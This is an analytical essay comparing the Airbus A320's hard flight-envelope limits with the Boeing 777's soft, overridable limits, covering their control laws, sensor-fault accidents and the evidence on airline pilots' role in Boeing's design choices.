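In a steady pull-up with the nose rising at 1° per second (0.01745 radians per second), the pitch-rate term is (122 / 9.81) × 0.01745 = 0.22 at any airspeed. The load-factor term, V × *q* / g, increases with airspeed because turning the flight path at a given rate takes more force when the aircraft is moving faster.

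| Airspeed | Pitch-rate term | Load-factor term | C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m/s (156 knots) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 122 m/s (237 knots) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 240 m/s (467 knots) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

(The last column adds the terms before rounding.) The pitch rate makes up 60% of C* at 80 m/s, near approach speed, and about a third at 240 m/s.

If a control law held C* exactly proportional to stick position, the g produced by a given stick position would vary with speed. In a steady pull-up, the formula reduces to C* = Δ*n* × (1 + 122/V), so a stick position that produced an extra 0.17 g at 80 m/s would produce an extra 0.29 g at 240 m/s. Niedermeier and Lambregts write in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* that Airbus instead uses a version in which the weighting of pitch rate changes with airspeed, though few details are public. The changing weighting lets the A320 use a C*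 law while the stick still commands load factor, as Briere and colleagues describe.

C* began in 1966 as a test of handling. Engineers plotted an aircraft's C* after a sudden pull on the stick and checked whether the curve stayed within certain bounds. Niedermeier and Lambregts consider the test long discredited, because a pilot cannot choose pitch rate and load factor separately. An extra 0.2 g always comes with a pitch rate of about 1.4° per second at 80 m/s and 0.5° per second at 240 m/s. C* can still be a suitable quantity for a computer to control. The Concorde pilots had preferred it to pitch rate alone, and Airbus has used it in flight on all its fly-by-wire airliners, with other laws for take-off and the landing flare.

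### When the pilot lets go

With the stick at the centre, the computers hold the load factor at about 1 g, so the flight path stays nearly straight and a climbing aircraft keeps climbing. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that the control law does not measure the path itself, so gusts and thrust changes gradually push the aircraft off it, and the pilot must occasionally correct it.

The same behaviour removes a safeguard that older airliners have. If a pilot raises the nose of an older airliner a few degrees, leaves the thrust alone and lets go of the controls, the aircraft slows and loses lift, then its nose drops and it picks up speed again. It returns by itself to the speed for which the pilot trimmed it, which engineers call speed stability. In an A320 the computers keep raising the elevators to hold 1 g as the speed falls, and then move the stabiliser to match. Without another safeguard,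 the aircraft would climb and slow down until it stalled. In practice automatic thrust usually holds the speed.

US airworthiness rules require speed stability, which means that the pilot has to pull to fly slower than the trimmed speed, and the aircraft must return towards that speed when the pilot lets go. A C* control law does not meet this requirement. Niedermeier and Lambregts, citing a 1995 paper by D. Chatrenet, write that Airbus compensated by using the protections against high angle of attack and overspeed to restore speed stability at the edges of the envelope. Briere and colleagues list static stability and envelope protection among the new topics that the authorities had to settle before certifying the aircraft.

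The A320's protections were therefore partly a condition of getting this control law approved, a more specific motive than a general wish for safety. That condition does not explain all of the protections. The control law lacked only a hands-off tendency to return to a safe speed, which has nothing to do with bank angle. A system that lowered the nose at low speed but gave way to a hard enough pull could also have supplied that tendency. Such a system would have been awkward to build with the A320's sidestick, which has springs but no motors to make it heavier near a limit.

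### The limits and what happens at them

In an early explanation of the aircraft, later quoted by FlightGlobal, Airbus said that "the A320 lives in a box". Briere and colleagues draw the box as a diagram with the limits marked on it. The table combines their figures with the behaviour Niedermeier and Lambregts describe.

| Quantity | Limit in Normal Law | Stick held against the stop |
|---|---|---|
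| Load factor | +2.5 g and −1.0 g | The load reaches the limit and goes no further |
| Angle of attack | A maximum, generally below the angle of greatest lift | The aircraft flies at that maximum |
| Pitch attitude | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | The nose stops at the limit |
| Bank | 65° (67° in other sources) | The roll stops, and the bank stays there |
| Overspeed | Maximum operating speed + 6 knots | The computers raise the nose despite forward stick |

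The limit a pilot reaches first depends on speed. In the earlier example of an airliner that stalls at 130 knots, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back reaches the angle-of-attack limit first below about 206 knots, and the load factor limit first above that speed.

Near the stall, the computers switch the stick from commanding load factor to commanding angle of attack. With the stick at the centre, the aircraft holds the angle at which the protection came on, and with the stick fully back it flies at the greatest angle the system permits. A pilot near the stall can therefore let go of the stick safely, or pull it fully back and get nearly all the lift the wing can give. Another function, alpha floor, automatically increases engine thrust when the aircraft is short of speed and energy.

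At high speed the computers add a nose-up command, and as the speed rises above the maximum, they remove the pilot's ability to lower the nose with the stick. The automatic trim also stops.

The limits on pitch attitude take effect earlier than those on angle of attack and speed. In a 30° climb, gravity alone slows an aircraft by half a g, or about 9.5 knots every second, though engine thrust offsets some of the loss. Stopping the nose at 30° up slows the approach to the angle-of-attack limit, and stopping it at 15° down slows the approach to overspeed.

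The diagram by Briere and colleagues shows a bank limit of 65°, whereas SKYbrary and other descriptions of the aircraft in service list 67°. Briere and colleagues do not explain their figure, which may be rounded or an early figure. The difference matters little, because a level turn reaches the 2.5 g load factor limit at 66.4°, between the two settings. At 67° and 2.5 g, the vertical part of the lift is 2.5 × cos 67° = 0.98 of the weight, so the aircraft begins to sink gently.

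### The case for hard limits

Briere and colleagues write that the main advantage of the protections is that they allow the pilot "to react rapidly without hesitation", knowing that the result will not be critical. Their claim is about how pilots behave, not about whether computers judge danger better. A pilot in an older airliner who needs to climb at once has to pull hard without stalling the wing or bending the structure. Without a precise sense of either limit, the pilot approaches it cautiously and leaves a margin. In an A320 the pilot can pull the stick to the stop, and the computers take the aircraft to the limit but not past it.

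In the conference paper *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe the cases they had in mind for the limits. One is windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift near the ground. Another is an avoidance manoeuvre, in which the pilot can concentrate on the path to follow without worrying about stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

A rough calculation shows how much less height an aircraft could gain if its pilot hesitates. An aircraft that pulls up at *n* g from level flight rises ½ × (*n* − 1) × g × t² in t seconds, ignoring the time the load takes to build up.

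| Load factor in the pull-up | Height gained in 2 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1.5 g | 10 m |
| 2.5 g | 29 m |
| 3.0 g | 39 m |

A cautious pilot who stops at 1.5 g gives up 19 metres compared with one who pulls the full 2.5 g the A320 allows. A pilot who would have gone to 3 g, which a sound structure should survive, loses 10 metres because of the hard limit. The case for a hard limit therefore depends on how often pilots hold back and how often they would need to exceed 2.5 g. Briere and colleagues give no figures for either. An engineer could accept everything they write about hesitation and still want a limit that pilots can override.

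Airbus has since cited accident rates in support of envelope protection. In *A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler*, Malinge (2021), Airbus's chief product safety officer, recalls that Ziegler expected it to reduce loss of control in flight. Malinge puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents at 0.01 per million flights for the newest generation of jets and 0.07 for the one before. But a quarter of the newest generation is not Airbus, and Airbus itself counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among airliners with envelope protection. The comparison therefore favours protection in general and cannot separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones. Engines, displays and training also changed between the generations.

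### What the argument assumes about sensors

A pilot can trust the stop only if the computers have correct values for the aircraft's speed, angle of attack and load. To guard against computer failures, the designers gave each computer two channels that check each other. They also used different processors and software in the two types of computer, so that a single design fault should not stop them all. To guard against bad sensor data, they relied mainly on comparing sources, and the control laws use information only when at least two independent sources match. When too few sources remain to compare, the aircraft loses its protections. In the version that Traverse and colleagues describe, an aircraft with one working air-data and inertial unit out of three still has load-factor control, but with warnings in place of protections. With none working, the stick moves the surfaces directly.

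The system's weak point is that two sensors can agree and both be wrong. In November 2008 a crew flew an A320 from Perpignan in France on a check flight before its return to its owner. Two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place. The computers treated the readings from the two frozen vanes as correct and rejected the third, which was working. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test the low-speed protection, which did not activate. As the speed fell, the automatic trim ran the stabiliser to its full nose-up stop, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Niedermeier and Lambregts add that the system had by then dropped out of Normal Law, so the crew needed to trim by hand but never did.

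False data can also make a protection act when nothing is wrong. In October 2008 an A330 cruising near Learmonth in Australia pitched down sharply twice because its computers acted on false spikes in the angle-of-attack signal. The vertical load reached −0.8 g. Australian investigators called the incident the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

Bad data can also affect Boeing's aircraft. In 2005 a faulty accelerometer signal caused a 777 near Perth to pitch nose-up to nearly 20°. If a stall signal is false, however, a pilot can pull through a soft limit, whereas a hard limit blocks the pull for as long as the false signal lasts and Normal Law stays in force.

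The protections can cause problems even when the sensors work correctly. In 2000, turbulence over the North Atlantic set off the angle-of-attack protection on an A340. The pilots did not touch the sidestick for 18 seconds, and the aircraft held the angle at which the protection had engaged. It climbed from 36,000 to 38,400 feet, at up to about 6,000 feet per minute, and came dangerously close to an A330 at 37,000 feet. A slight push on the stick would have restored the normal law, but the crew did not know this was needed because no sound or message alerted them that the protection was active.

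The protections have a much better record when the sensors work. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport flying between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths, none involving a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed soon after, one at Perpignan and one over the Atlantic in 2009, and in both a sensor fault had disabled the protection. In the 2009 accident, the co-pilot of an A330 held the nose up for long periods while the stall warning sounded. Pulling back like that is safe in Normal Law but can stall the aircraft in Alternate Law, so the designers' argument also depends on the pilot knowing, under stress, which law is in force.

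### Where the limits sit

The designers could adjust the limits throughout development. They first worked out the control laws and protections with a computer model of the aircraft's motion, and from 1984 test pilots tested them in a simulator with a copy of the A320 cockpit. Briere and colleagues report that engineers built equipment for the flight tests that let them switch between several prepared settings, including different limits and thresholds. On the later A340, the designers reinforced the angle-of-attack protection to suit that aircraft's aerodynamics. Many of the limits therefore rest on engineering judgement about one type of aircraft.

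Some hard limits take more away from the pilot than others. The angle-of-attack limit takes away very little, because the wing is already near its greatest lift and a pilot who went past the limit would usually end up with less lift. The bank limit takes away more, because an aircraft can bank to 68° or steeper at low load without being overstressed. That limit reflects the designers' belief that no airliner pilot has good reason to bank further.

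The load factor limit is the most disputable, because limit load is well below ultimate load. Briere and colleagues do not explain why they stopped at 2.5 g, but given their own argument they had little choice. Above limit load, the rules allow the structure to bend permanently. If full back stick gave 3.5 g, any pilot who trusted the limit and pulled to the stop might damage the aircraft, and pilots would learn to hold back again. A hard limit that pilots can use without thinking therefore has to be 2.5 g or lower, so they cannot use the strength between 2.5 g and 3.75 g even when they need it.

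## How the 777's designers let the pilot override

A 777 pilot can use the airframe's strength above 2.5 g, which the A320's flight controls don't allow. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, calls a soft limit "envelope protection" and a hard limit "envelope limiting" in his handbook chapter *Boeing B-777*. Airbus uses the first term for its hard limits too. Bartley writes that the 777 uses protection throughout and that none of its functions limits what the pilot can do.

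### From the column to the elevator

When a 777 pilot pulls the control column, feel units behind it push back, and a motor makes them stiffer as the airspeed rises, as on Boeing's older jets. The command then reaches the elevators in four steps:

1. Sensors convert the column's position into an electrical signal.
2. Four electronic units put the signal into digital form and send it over three data buses.
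3. Three primary flight computers each work out how far the elevators should move, using the column's position and the aircraft's measured speed and motion.
4. The four electronic units turn the computers' order into an analogue signal, and two hydraulic actuators move each elevator.

Each computer runs the calculation in three parallel lanes that check one another. It then compares its result with those of the other two computers and sends the middle value. If the three computers calculate elevator deflections of 3.0°, 3.1° and 9.0°, each sends 3.1°.

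Cables still work two of the spoilers and a backup control for the horizontal stabiliser. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995), the crew can fly the aircraft with these if all else fails.

Engineers could have put a hard limit in the third step, where the computers already decide how far the elevators move.

### A control law with a speed to return to

The 777's pitch law, C*U, starts from the same blend of pitch rate and load factor as the A320's C* law and adds a term for speed. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study by an American advisory body, describes a signal that combines pitch rate, load factor, speed error and column position. In simplified form, the computers keep moving the elevators until

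column demand − C* + K × (V − V_ref) = 0.

V is the airspeed, V_ref is a reference speed the pilot sets, and K determines how strongly the aircraft reacts to a difference between them. In steady flight C* is zero, because the load factor is 1 g and the nose is not rotating. The formula then reduces to column demand = K × (V_ref − V), so a pilot who holds the column back settles at a steady lower speed. An A320 pilot who holds the sidestick back keeps curving upwards until the aircraft reaches a limit.

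The pilot sets the reference speed with the trim switches on the wheel. On an older airliner these switches move the stabiliser to remove the force needed to hold the column. On the 777 they remove that force by changing the reference speed, and the computers move the elevators and later the stabiliser to suit. Lowering the flaps or the landing gear does not disturb the trim, so the pilot needs to trim only for a change of speed.

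Suppose a 777 and an A320 are each flying level at 250 knots, with automatic thrust off and nobody touching the controls, when a change in the wind reduces their airspeed by 20 knots. Both lose lift and start to sink. The A320's computers raise the elevators until the load factor is back at 1 g, and the aircraft flies on at about 230 knots with its nose slightly higher.

The 777's computers also respond to the missing 20 knots. Bartley gives no value for K, but if it were 0.005 per knot, they would target a C* of 0.005 × (−20) = −0.1. The earlier relation C* = Δ*n* × (1 + 122/V) then gives a load factor of about 0.95 g at 230 knots (118 m/s), and the nose drops by roughly a quarter of a degree per second. The aircraft descends and speeds up, and the nose-down demand shrinks as V approaches V_ref. If the speed overshoots 250 knots, the demand reverses and the nose rises.

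If thrust equals drag throughout, the aircraft loses (128.6² − 118.3²) / (2 × 9.81), or about 130 metres, of height while regaining the speed.

| After losing 20 knots, controls released | 777 | A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor the computers seek | Slightly under 1 g at first | 1 g |
| Flight path | Curves gently down, then levels | Stays nearly straight |
| Speed | Returns to 250 knots | Stays near 230 knots |
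| Height | About 130 m lower | Almost unchanged |

The difference between the two aircraft grows if a shortage of thrust lasts. If thrust falls short of drag by 2% of the weight and the pilot does nothing, the 777 settles into a descent of about 1.1° at close to its reference speed. It loses some 500 feet per minute, height it may need near the ground. The A320 holds its height and loses another 20 knots about every 52 seconds, until its angle-of-attack protection takes over. In normal service, automatic thrust prevents either outcome.

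C*U provides speed stability throughout the flight envelope, so Boeing, unlike Airbus, did not need its protections to supply it. The reference speed also gave Boeing a simple way to build a soft limit. If the computers do not let V_ref go below a safe minimum, the aircraft returns to a safe speed when the pilot lets go of the column.

### Where each protection begins and how it resists

| Quantity | Where the 777 begins to resist | How it resists | When the pilot lets go |
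|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | About 35° | Motors turn the wheel back | Rolls back to 30° or less |
| Low speed | A minimum speed above the stall | Trim stops and column force rises | Nose drops to regain the reference speed |
| High speed | Maximum operating speed | Trim stops and column force rises | Nose rises to regain the reference speed |
| Load factor | No set point | Ordinary column feel only | Load returns towards 1 g |

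Bartley lists no protection for pitch attitude, whereas the A320 has one.

The bank figures come from Peter Henley, who flew a 777-300 for *Flight International* in 2001. He described the force needed to go past 35° as "distinct and abnormal", but neither he nor Bartley gives a figure for it. Up to 30° of bank, the computers add the extra lift that a level turn needs. Beyond that, the pilot must also pull the column. A pilot is therefore unlikely to hold a level turn at 60° without noticing, because it takes a sustained force on the wheel and a pull on the column to about 2 g.

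The two designs behave almost the same when the pilot lets go, because an A320 returns to 33° of bank, and they differ only when the pilot keeps pushing.

Near the stall, the resistance increases in stages. A Boeing diagram in an FAA report (2022) on low-speed alerts shows a beeper and a caution light coming on once the speed has fallen 30% of the way into an amber band on the speed display. On Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, the trim also stops at that point and the column force starts to build faster, then climbs rapidly as the speed drops further. If the autothrottle is inactive, it activates 8 knots below its minimum speed.

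Henley tried an approach to the stall with the flaps at 5° and the autothrottle off. He kept pulling against a much heavier column, which began to shake at 128 knots, and at 124 knots he felt the airframe buffet as the airflow started to separate. He thought that no crew could fail to notice so many warnings. But he was a test pilot deliberately slowing the aircraft, so his flight is weak evidence of what a tired crew that has lost track of its speed would notice. The stall protection may also be unavailable close to the ground. *B777 FBW flight envelope protection* (FullWings, 2004), a Boeing pilot's post on the PPRuNe forum, states that it is off below 100 feet on approach and below 400 feet after take-off.

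Overspeed protection works similarly. The pilot cannot trim the aircraft to fly faster than its maximum operating speed, but can exceed that speed by holding a heavy forward push on the control column.

Soft limits work least well for load factor. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the US Air Line Pilots Association, notes that the 777 gives no warning at 2.5 g. The column gets heavier as the pilot pulls, but nothing marks the limit. Rogers favoured soft limits but wanted Boeing to add a signal. Airliners seldom carry a g meter, so a 777 pilot pulling up from a mountain can use the strength above 2.5 g but has to guess how much of it is left. Briere and colleagues had this hesitation in mind when they argued for a stop.

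### Controls that move by themselves

The 777's autopilot moves the pilots' controls as well as the control surfaces, using motors that Bartley calls backdrive actuators. When the autopilot banks the aircraft the wheel turns, and when it raises the nose the column comes back, so the pilots can see what the autopilot is doing. The same kind of motor supplies the force in the bank protection. The autothrottle also moves the power levers. When Henley pressed a switch on take-off, it pushed them forward to full power. On the A320 the levers stay still while the automatic thrust changes engine power.

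In the 777, a mechanical link joins the captain's column, wheel and pedals to the first officer's, so each pilot feels what the other is doing and the computers never receive two conflicting commands. According to SmartCockpit, a site with training material for airline pilots, if one set of controls jams, the other pilot can still fly the aircraft by pushing hard enough to overcome the jam. The A320's two sidesticks have no such link.

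Pilots can judge whether to override a protection only if they know it is acting. The crew of the A340 that climbed 2,400 feet over the Atlantic in 2000 did not know that its angle-of-attack protection had engaged. On a 777, both pilots can see the bank protection acting because backdrive turns the large control wheel in front of each of them.

### Switching the computers off

The 777 also has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the three primary flight computers. This puts the aircraft in Direct mode, where the four electronic units send the pilots' commands straight to the actuators, without C*U or the protections. The aircraft can also enter this mode by itself, for instance if all three computers fail. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, points out that Airbus pilots have no equivalent single switch.

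The switch is for use when the flight computers malfunction. It would be little help to a pilot with only a few seconds to avoid a hill, who would have to find it on the overhead panel and would then lose stall protection when it was most needed. In that situation pilots rely on the soft limit, which they can exceed without using the switch.

### The 757 trials and a landing in 1994

Boeing tried the 777's control laws on a modified 757 in the summer of 1992, before full-scale design of the flight control system. The first officer's controls worked through the new laws, and the captain's stayed connected to the 757's normal mechanical system, so the captain could always take over. Pilots from Boeing, its customers and the regulators flew the modified 757.

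Bartley writes that the 757 in Boeing's trial carried the control laws and features he describes. The soft limits therefore existed by 1992, nine years before his chapter, so he was not inventing a justification for an accident of design. He reports no flights in which pilots compared a soft limit with a hard one, and Airbus's A300 trial also lacked that comparison.

Bartley adds that the 777 handled very much like the test aircraft, though one landing casts some doubt on this. On 24 July 1994, in the 777's 35th test landing, the automatic speedbrakes came up after touchdown and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back, the nose rose too far, and he pushed forward. The cycle repeated twice more before the other pilot stepped in and the nosewheel touched down. The elevators were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them.

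The National Research Council study, which uses data from Boeing's McWha, describes the investigation. Engineers asked pilots to hold a precise nose attitude while rolling along the runway on the main wheels. This was extremely difficult in Normal mode, where the nose oscillated slightly, and much easier in Secondary mode, which lacks the C*U terms. The main cause was the C*U integrator, the same kind of term that had spoiled Concorde's landing flare. Boeing cut its strength from 8.0 to 3.0 at touchdown and later added a filter to the column signal.

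None of the first five test pilots had met the problem. The simulator had the same fault, but nobody had tested it in a way that revealed it. The conventional column did not by itself make the aircraft handle as pilots expected, so Boeing had to adjust the control law behind it until it did.

### The reasons Boeing gave

Bartley explains how the controls behave by saying that the aircraft should act in a way "consistent with a pilot's past training and experience". He calls the pilot's ability to override central to the design but gives little argument for it, saying only that the pilot may push through a protection if it seems necessary. He gives no example of an emergency. Fuller arguments for leaving the pilot with final authority come from outside Boeing.

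Rogers begins with the US regulation that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of an aircraft. American crews fly the A320 under the same rule, so it does not determine how to build a control system. His stronger argument is that designers cannot foresee every situation or sensor fault. He cites a conversation with John Cashman, Boeing's director of flight test, about lightning strikes that had welded both angle-of-attack vanes, and warns that a false stall signal could take control away from a crew unable to override it. This kind of fault made the A330 near Learmonth pitch down.

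Pilots who wanted an override also pointed to a China Airlines 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985, from about 40,000 feet to 9,000. As Evans tells it, the crew passed through 5 g in the recovery and lost large parts of the tail, but landed safely in San Francisco. A rough calculation shows what the extra load buys. An aircraft pulling *n* g out of a dive of angle γ at a constant speed V loses (V²/g) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)] of height before it levels out. For a 30° dive at 200 m/s (389 knots):

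| Load factor in the recovery | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 349 m |
| 3.75 g | 194 m |
| 5 g | 134 m |

Going from limit load to ultimate load saves 155 metres, which could be enough to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. But the 747SP had about 9,000 feet left when its crew regained control, so the accident does not prove that 2.5 g would have been too little. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that an A340 would not have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have made it descend to keep its speed. He also doubted that airlines could train pilots to use an override, since there was no data to base a procedure on. Neither side had figures for how often pilots need more than 2.5 g.

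Pilots' past training explains much of the 777's design, including the column, the control force that grows with speed, the speed stability and the moving power levers. It is a weaker reason for the soft limits, because pilots had not learned on earlier Boeings to expect the wheel to push back at 35° of bank. They had learned to expect more response from a harder pull, and a hard limit would break that expectation. But few airline pilots had ever pulled hard enough to reach the point where hard and soft limits differ.

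Airbus also combined conventional feel with hard limits. Near the ground, the A320's computers add a nose-down tendency so that the pilot has to hold the stick back in the flare, "as in a conventional aircraft", according to an Airbus manual quoted in Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*. Boeing dropped conventional traits it considered a nuisance. The 777 needs no retrimming when the flaps move, and it applies rudder by itself when an engine fails. Henley thought the automatic rudder was open to debate because it can hide the failure from the pilot. Bartley says the designers kept the desirable traits of older aircraft and removed the rest. They counted the power to exceed a limit among the desirable traits because they believed the pilot should decide, which past training cannot explain.

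The column may also have made a soft limit more practical. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, an American flight research company, suggesting that a rising force works poorly as a limit on a controller that moves only a short distance. He thought Airbus might have had no choice but to use hard limits with its sidestick. His account of the research is second-hand, and a switch on the stick could still have provided an override. But if the research was right, Boeing's wish to keep a familiar column also gave it a control better suited to a soft limit.

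## What Boeing asked airline pilots, and what they answered

Boeing involved airlines in the design of the 777 far more than in any of its earlier jets, and the aircraft ended up with familiar control columns and limits that pilots can override. This does not show that airline pilots demanded both. Choosing a column over a sidestick does not settle whether the two pilots' controls move together, or whether the limits are soft (pilots can override them) or hard, so each choice needs its own evidence of what pilots said. Concorde, for example, had columns that moved with the autopilot, but the last stage of its stall protection was apparently a hard limit.

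### The eight partner airlines

In January 1990 Boeing invited eight airlines to help define its new aircraft: All Nippon Airways (ANA), American, British Airways, Cathay Pacific, Delta, Japan Airlines, Qantas and United. At the first meeting it gave them a 23-page questionnaire. By March the group had agreed on an outline with a cabin nearly as wide as the 747's, up to 325 seats, electronic cockpit displays and fly-by-wire controls. The outline did not settle whether pilots would have a control column or a sidestick, or how the flight envelope limits would work.

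Gordon McKinzie, the engineer who managed the 777 programme at United, had dealt with Boeing's engineering director since 1989, according to Design News (1996). After United placed the first order in October 1990, the four launch customers (ANA, British Airways, Japan Airlines and United) set up offices in Seattle and sent what IEEE Spectrum describes as teams of engineers.

In *The Boeing 777*, Glende (1997), Boeing's chief engineer for 777 systems, writes that each part of the aircraft had a team from engineering, manufacturing, purchasing, customer services, quality assurance and finance, and that airline representatives often joined it. He does not list flight operations among the regular members. He also says that the airlines' requirements could contradict one another, so Boeing had to choose between them.

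ANA's requests are the best documented. Its manager of 777 engineering, Kazuo Matsuura, told FlightGlobal that the airline had raised about 500 issues. Roughly a third were requests for information, and the rest, over 300, implied a design change. ANA pressed for a wing without folding tips, a slightly longer fuselage, a choice of tyres and a guaranteed life of 44,000 flights instead of 40,000. It cared most about reliability and ease of maintenance. Matsuura did not mention any requests about the flight controls.

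United's best-known requests concerned the cabin. According to the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *The New 777*, flight crews helped design the aircraft, but the article is about flight attendants, mechanics and cleaners. They influenced the galleys, lavatories and reading lights, and United asked for five more inches of cabin width. This doesn't rule out requests from pilots about the controls, since engineering managers naturally remembered engineering matters and the newspaper wrote about what passengers would notice.

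### What the pilots did

Graeber, Boeing's chief engineer for human factors, writes in *The Role of Human Factors in Improving Aviation Safety* that airline flight crews worked with the design teams from the beginning. Eleven of the first operators also took part in flight deck reviews early in the design. For the last review, crews flew the 777 engineering simulator through normal and abnormal situations.

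This group was larger than the original eight airlines, and its pilots judged a working simulator as well as drawings. Graeber gives the number of airlines but not the number of pilots or their individual verdicts. He presents the simulator sessions as a check that the flight deck worked for its crews, not as a way to choose between two kinds of control.

Some customers' pilots also flew Boeing's modified 757 in 1992. They could say whether the wheel force at 35° of bank was too light or too heavy, but the column and the soft limits were already in place.

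More than 30 years later, Boeing still uses airline crews mainly to check a design. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes a programme in which more than 200 customer pilots faced surprise malfunctions in a simulator of the newest 777. Their reactions helped Boeing show that crews could do all the necessary tasks safely. A successful test of this kind shows that pilots can work with the controls, even if many would have preferred different ones.

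### Column or sidestick

Boeing tried sidesticks before it consulted the eight airlines. Aviation Week (June 1987) reported from Buffalo, New York, that the company was evaluating them in a simulator along with new fly-by-wire control laws. Both were for the 7J7, a smaller airliner that Boeing planned for the early 1990s but never launched. Calspan is based in Buffalo, so this work may be connected with the unpublished Boeing and Calspan research on control forces that Rogers mentioned.

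The same people brought some of this experience to the 777. Brian Kelly tested flight control interfaces for the 7J7 and from 1991 managed parts of the 777 flight deck's development, according to his biography on MIT OpenCourseWare. Boeing therefore knew about sidesticks when it kept the column. It had studied them by 1987 and was flying the 777's control laws with a column by 1992. It is much harder to establish what the airline pilots said between those dates.

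Boeing's own people said the company kept the column because pilots were already used to it. Glende writes that the 777 kept conventional controls "to retain existing pilot cues". Frank Santoni, the 777's chief pilot, made a similar case at the Farnborough Air Show, in a statement published by Boeing (2000). He said that 91% of commercial jets had a wheel and column, and that nine out of ten pilots had trained on such controls. Neither man said Boeing chose the column because airline pilots had voted for it.

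Santoni's figures are good evidence that a column would be familiar to pilots, but weak evidence that they preferred it. Boeing had built a large share of those jets, and most pilots had never flown an airliner without a column. Santoni was also speaking at a trade show, where Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders.

Pilots tell a more dramatic version. In *Fifi slimline*, a discussion on an airline pilots' forum, an anonymous contributor recalls being told that senior United captains found a stick in a 777 cockpit mock-up and told Boeing that no United aircraft would ever have one, and that Boeing then put in a column.

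The story is possible, since Boeing had been testing sidesticks a few years earlier. But the contributor adds that United soon ordered many Airbus aircraft with sidesticks, and guesses that a more junior group of captains had assessed them. United ordered the A320 in 1992, less than two years after it ordered the 777, so any veto its captains had over sidesticks was short-lived. A captain may have made the remark, but the story is not enough to show that it decided anything.

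Manufacturers sometimes say openly that customers' preferences decided their choice of controls. FlightGlobal reported that Bombardier considered fly-by-wire and a sidestick for its Learjet 85 business jet, then chose a column and cables after hearing from customers. Glende's paper and Santoni's presentation contain no equally direct statement from Boeing. FlightGlobal could not tell whether manufacturers that keep the column do so because of culture, conviction or a wish to keep a family of aircraft alike.

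### Whether the controls should move together

On the A320, the computers add the two pilots' stick movements together, up to the equivalent of one stick's full movement. If the captain pulls halfway back while the first officer pushes a quarter of the way forward, the aircraft responds as if one pilot had pulled a quarter of the way back. Equal and opposite movements cancel out. Neither pilot feels the other's stick move. Either can press a button to cut off the other stick, and a light and a spoken message indicate the change.

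Pilots affected details of this system after the A320 entered service. In *Airbus A320 flight controls* (Wezeman, 1996), a newsgroup discussion, Pete Mellor of City University in London compared two editions of the A320's operating manual. In the older edition, a stick that had been switched off could be switched back on only with its own button, but in the newer one either pilot's button would work. Two members of the British pilots' association told Mellor that pilots had wanted this change. His evidence for what pilots wanted is second-hand, but he could check the change itself in the manuals.

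While Boeing was still working on the 7J7, NASA had pilots test sidesticks, mainly to find out whether the captain's and first officer's needed to be coupled (Summers, Shannon and colleagues, *Fly-by-Wire Sidestick Controller Evaluation*, 1987). The 62 pilots came from NASA, commercial airlines and Douglas Aircraft, another airliner manufacturer. They flew a simulator of an advanced airliner at NASA's Ames Research Center in California.

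The researchers ran three tests:

- The pilots assessed the feel of the sidestick and the handling of the aircraft under different control laws.
- They tried alternative ways of coupling the two sticks.
- They tried alternative ways of coupling the sticks to the autopilot, which determine whether a stick moves when the autopilot is flying.

The team recorded the pilots' handling ratings and also measured how well they flew, because a pilot may fly accurately with an arrangement they dislike or make mistakes with one they like. The published accounts of the A300 and 757 flights lack this kind of side-by-side trial. The paper's abstract mentions recommendations for future flight decks but not which coupling came out best, so the number of pilots alone does not support Boeing's or Airbus's choice.

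All the alternatives in the study used sidesticks, so it did not test whether pilots preferred the column, and its three tests did not compare soft and hard limits. If all 62 pilots had answered one yes-or-no question and split evenly, the margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points either way, even for a random sample. The sample was not random, because it was drawn partly from one manufacturer.

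Later evidence supports linked controls more clearly. Field and Harris, in *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages*, questioned 157 airline pilots qualified on either fly-by-wire or conventional aircraft. The answers suggested that removing both the link between the pilots' controls and the autopilot-driven movement of those controls may have worsened communication in the cockpit. This agrees with the reason Santoni gave for Boeing's linked controls, that each pilot can see and feel what the other is commanding. But the survey covered aircraft already in service, so it could not have guided the A320's design choices.

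### Soft or hard limits

The claim that airline pilots chose the 777's override has the weakest support of all. Even the forum story about the United captains concerns only the stick. Graeber reports that crews reviewed the flight deck, and Bartley reports that customers' pilots flew the 757, but neither describes pilots choosing between soft and hard limits. In a 2000 statement, Boeing based its approach on the "belief that pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane" and presented that belief as its own. Unless better records appear, the claim rests on inference and later retelling.

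Airline pilots had mixed opinions about fly-by-wire before the 777. *Airline Requirements on a Fly-By-Wire Aircraft* (1986), a paper written from a pilot's point of view, rejects technology for its own sake but lists what pilots could gain, including quick access to the aircraft's full performance and automatic recovery when the aircraft runs short of performance. A hard limit with automatic thrust, which Airbus was then building into the A320, would provide much of this.

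The same year, Melvin (1986), of the American Air Line Pilots Association, was more doubtful. He wrote that systems that treat the pilot's input as a command for pitch rate or g, and trim the aircraft automatically, had proved useful in some military combat manoeuvres but might not be justified in more normal flying. His doubt applies to the A320's response to the stick, and much less to the 777's, because Boeing kept a speed for the pilot to trim to. It does not concern the override.

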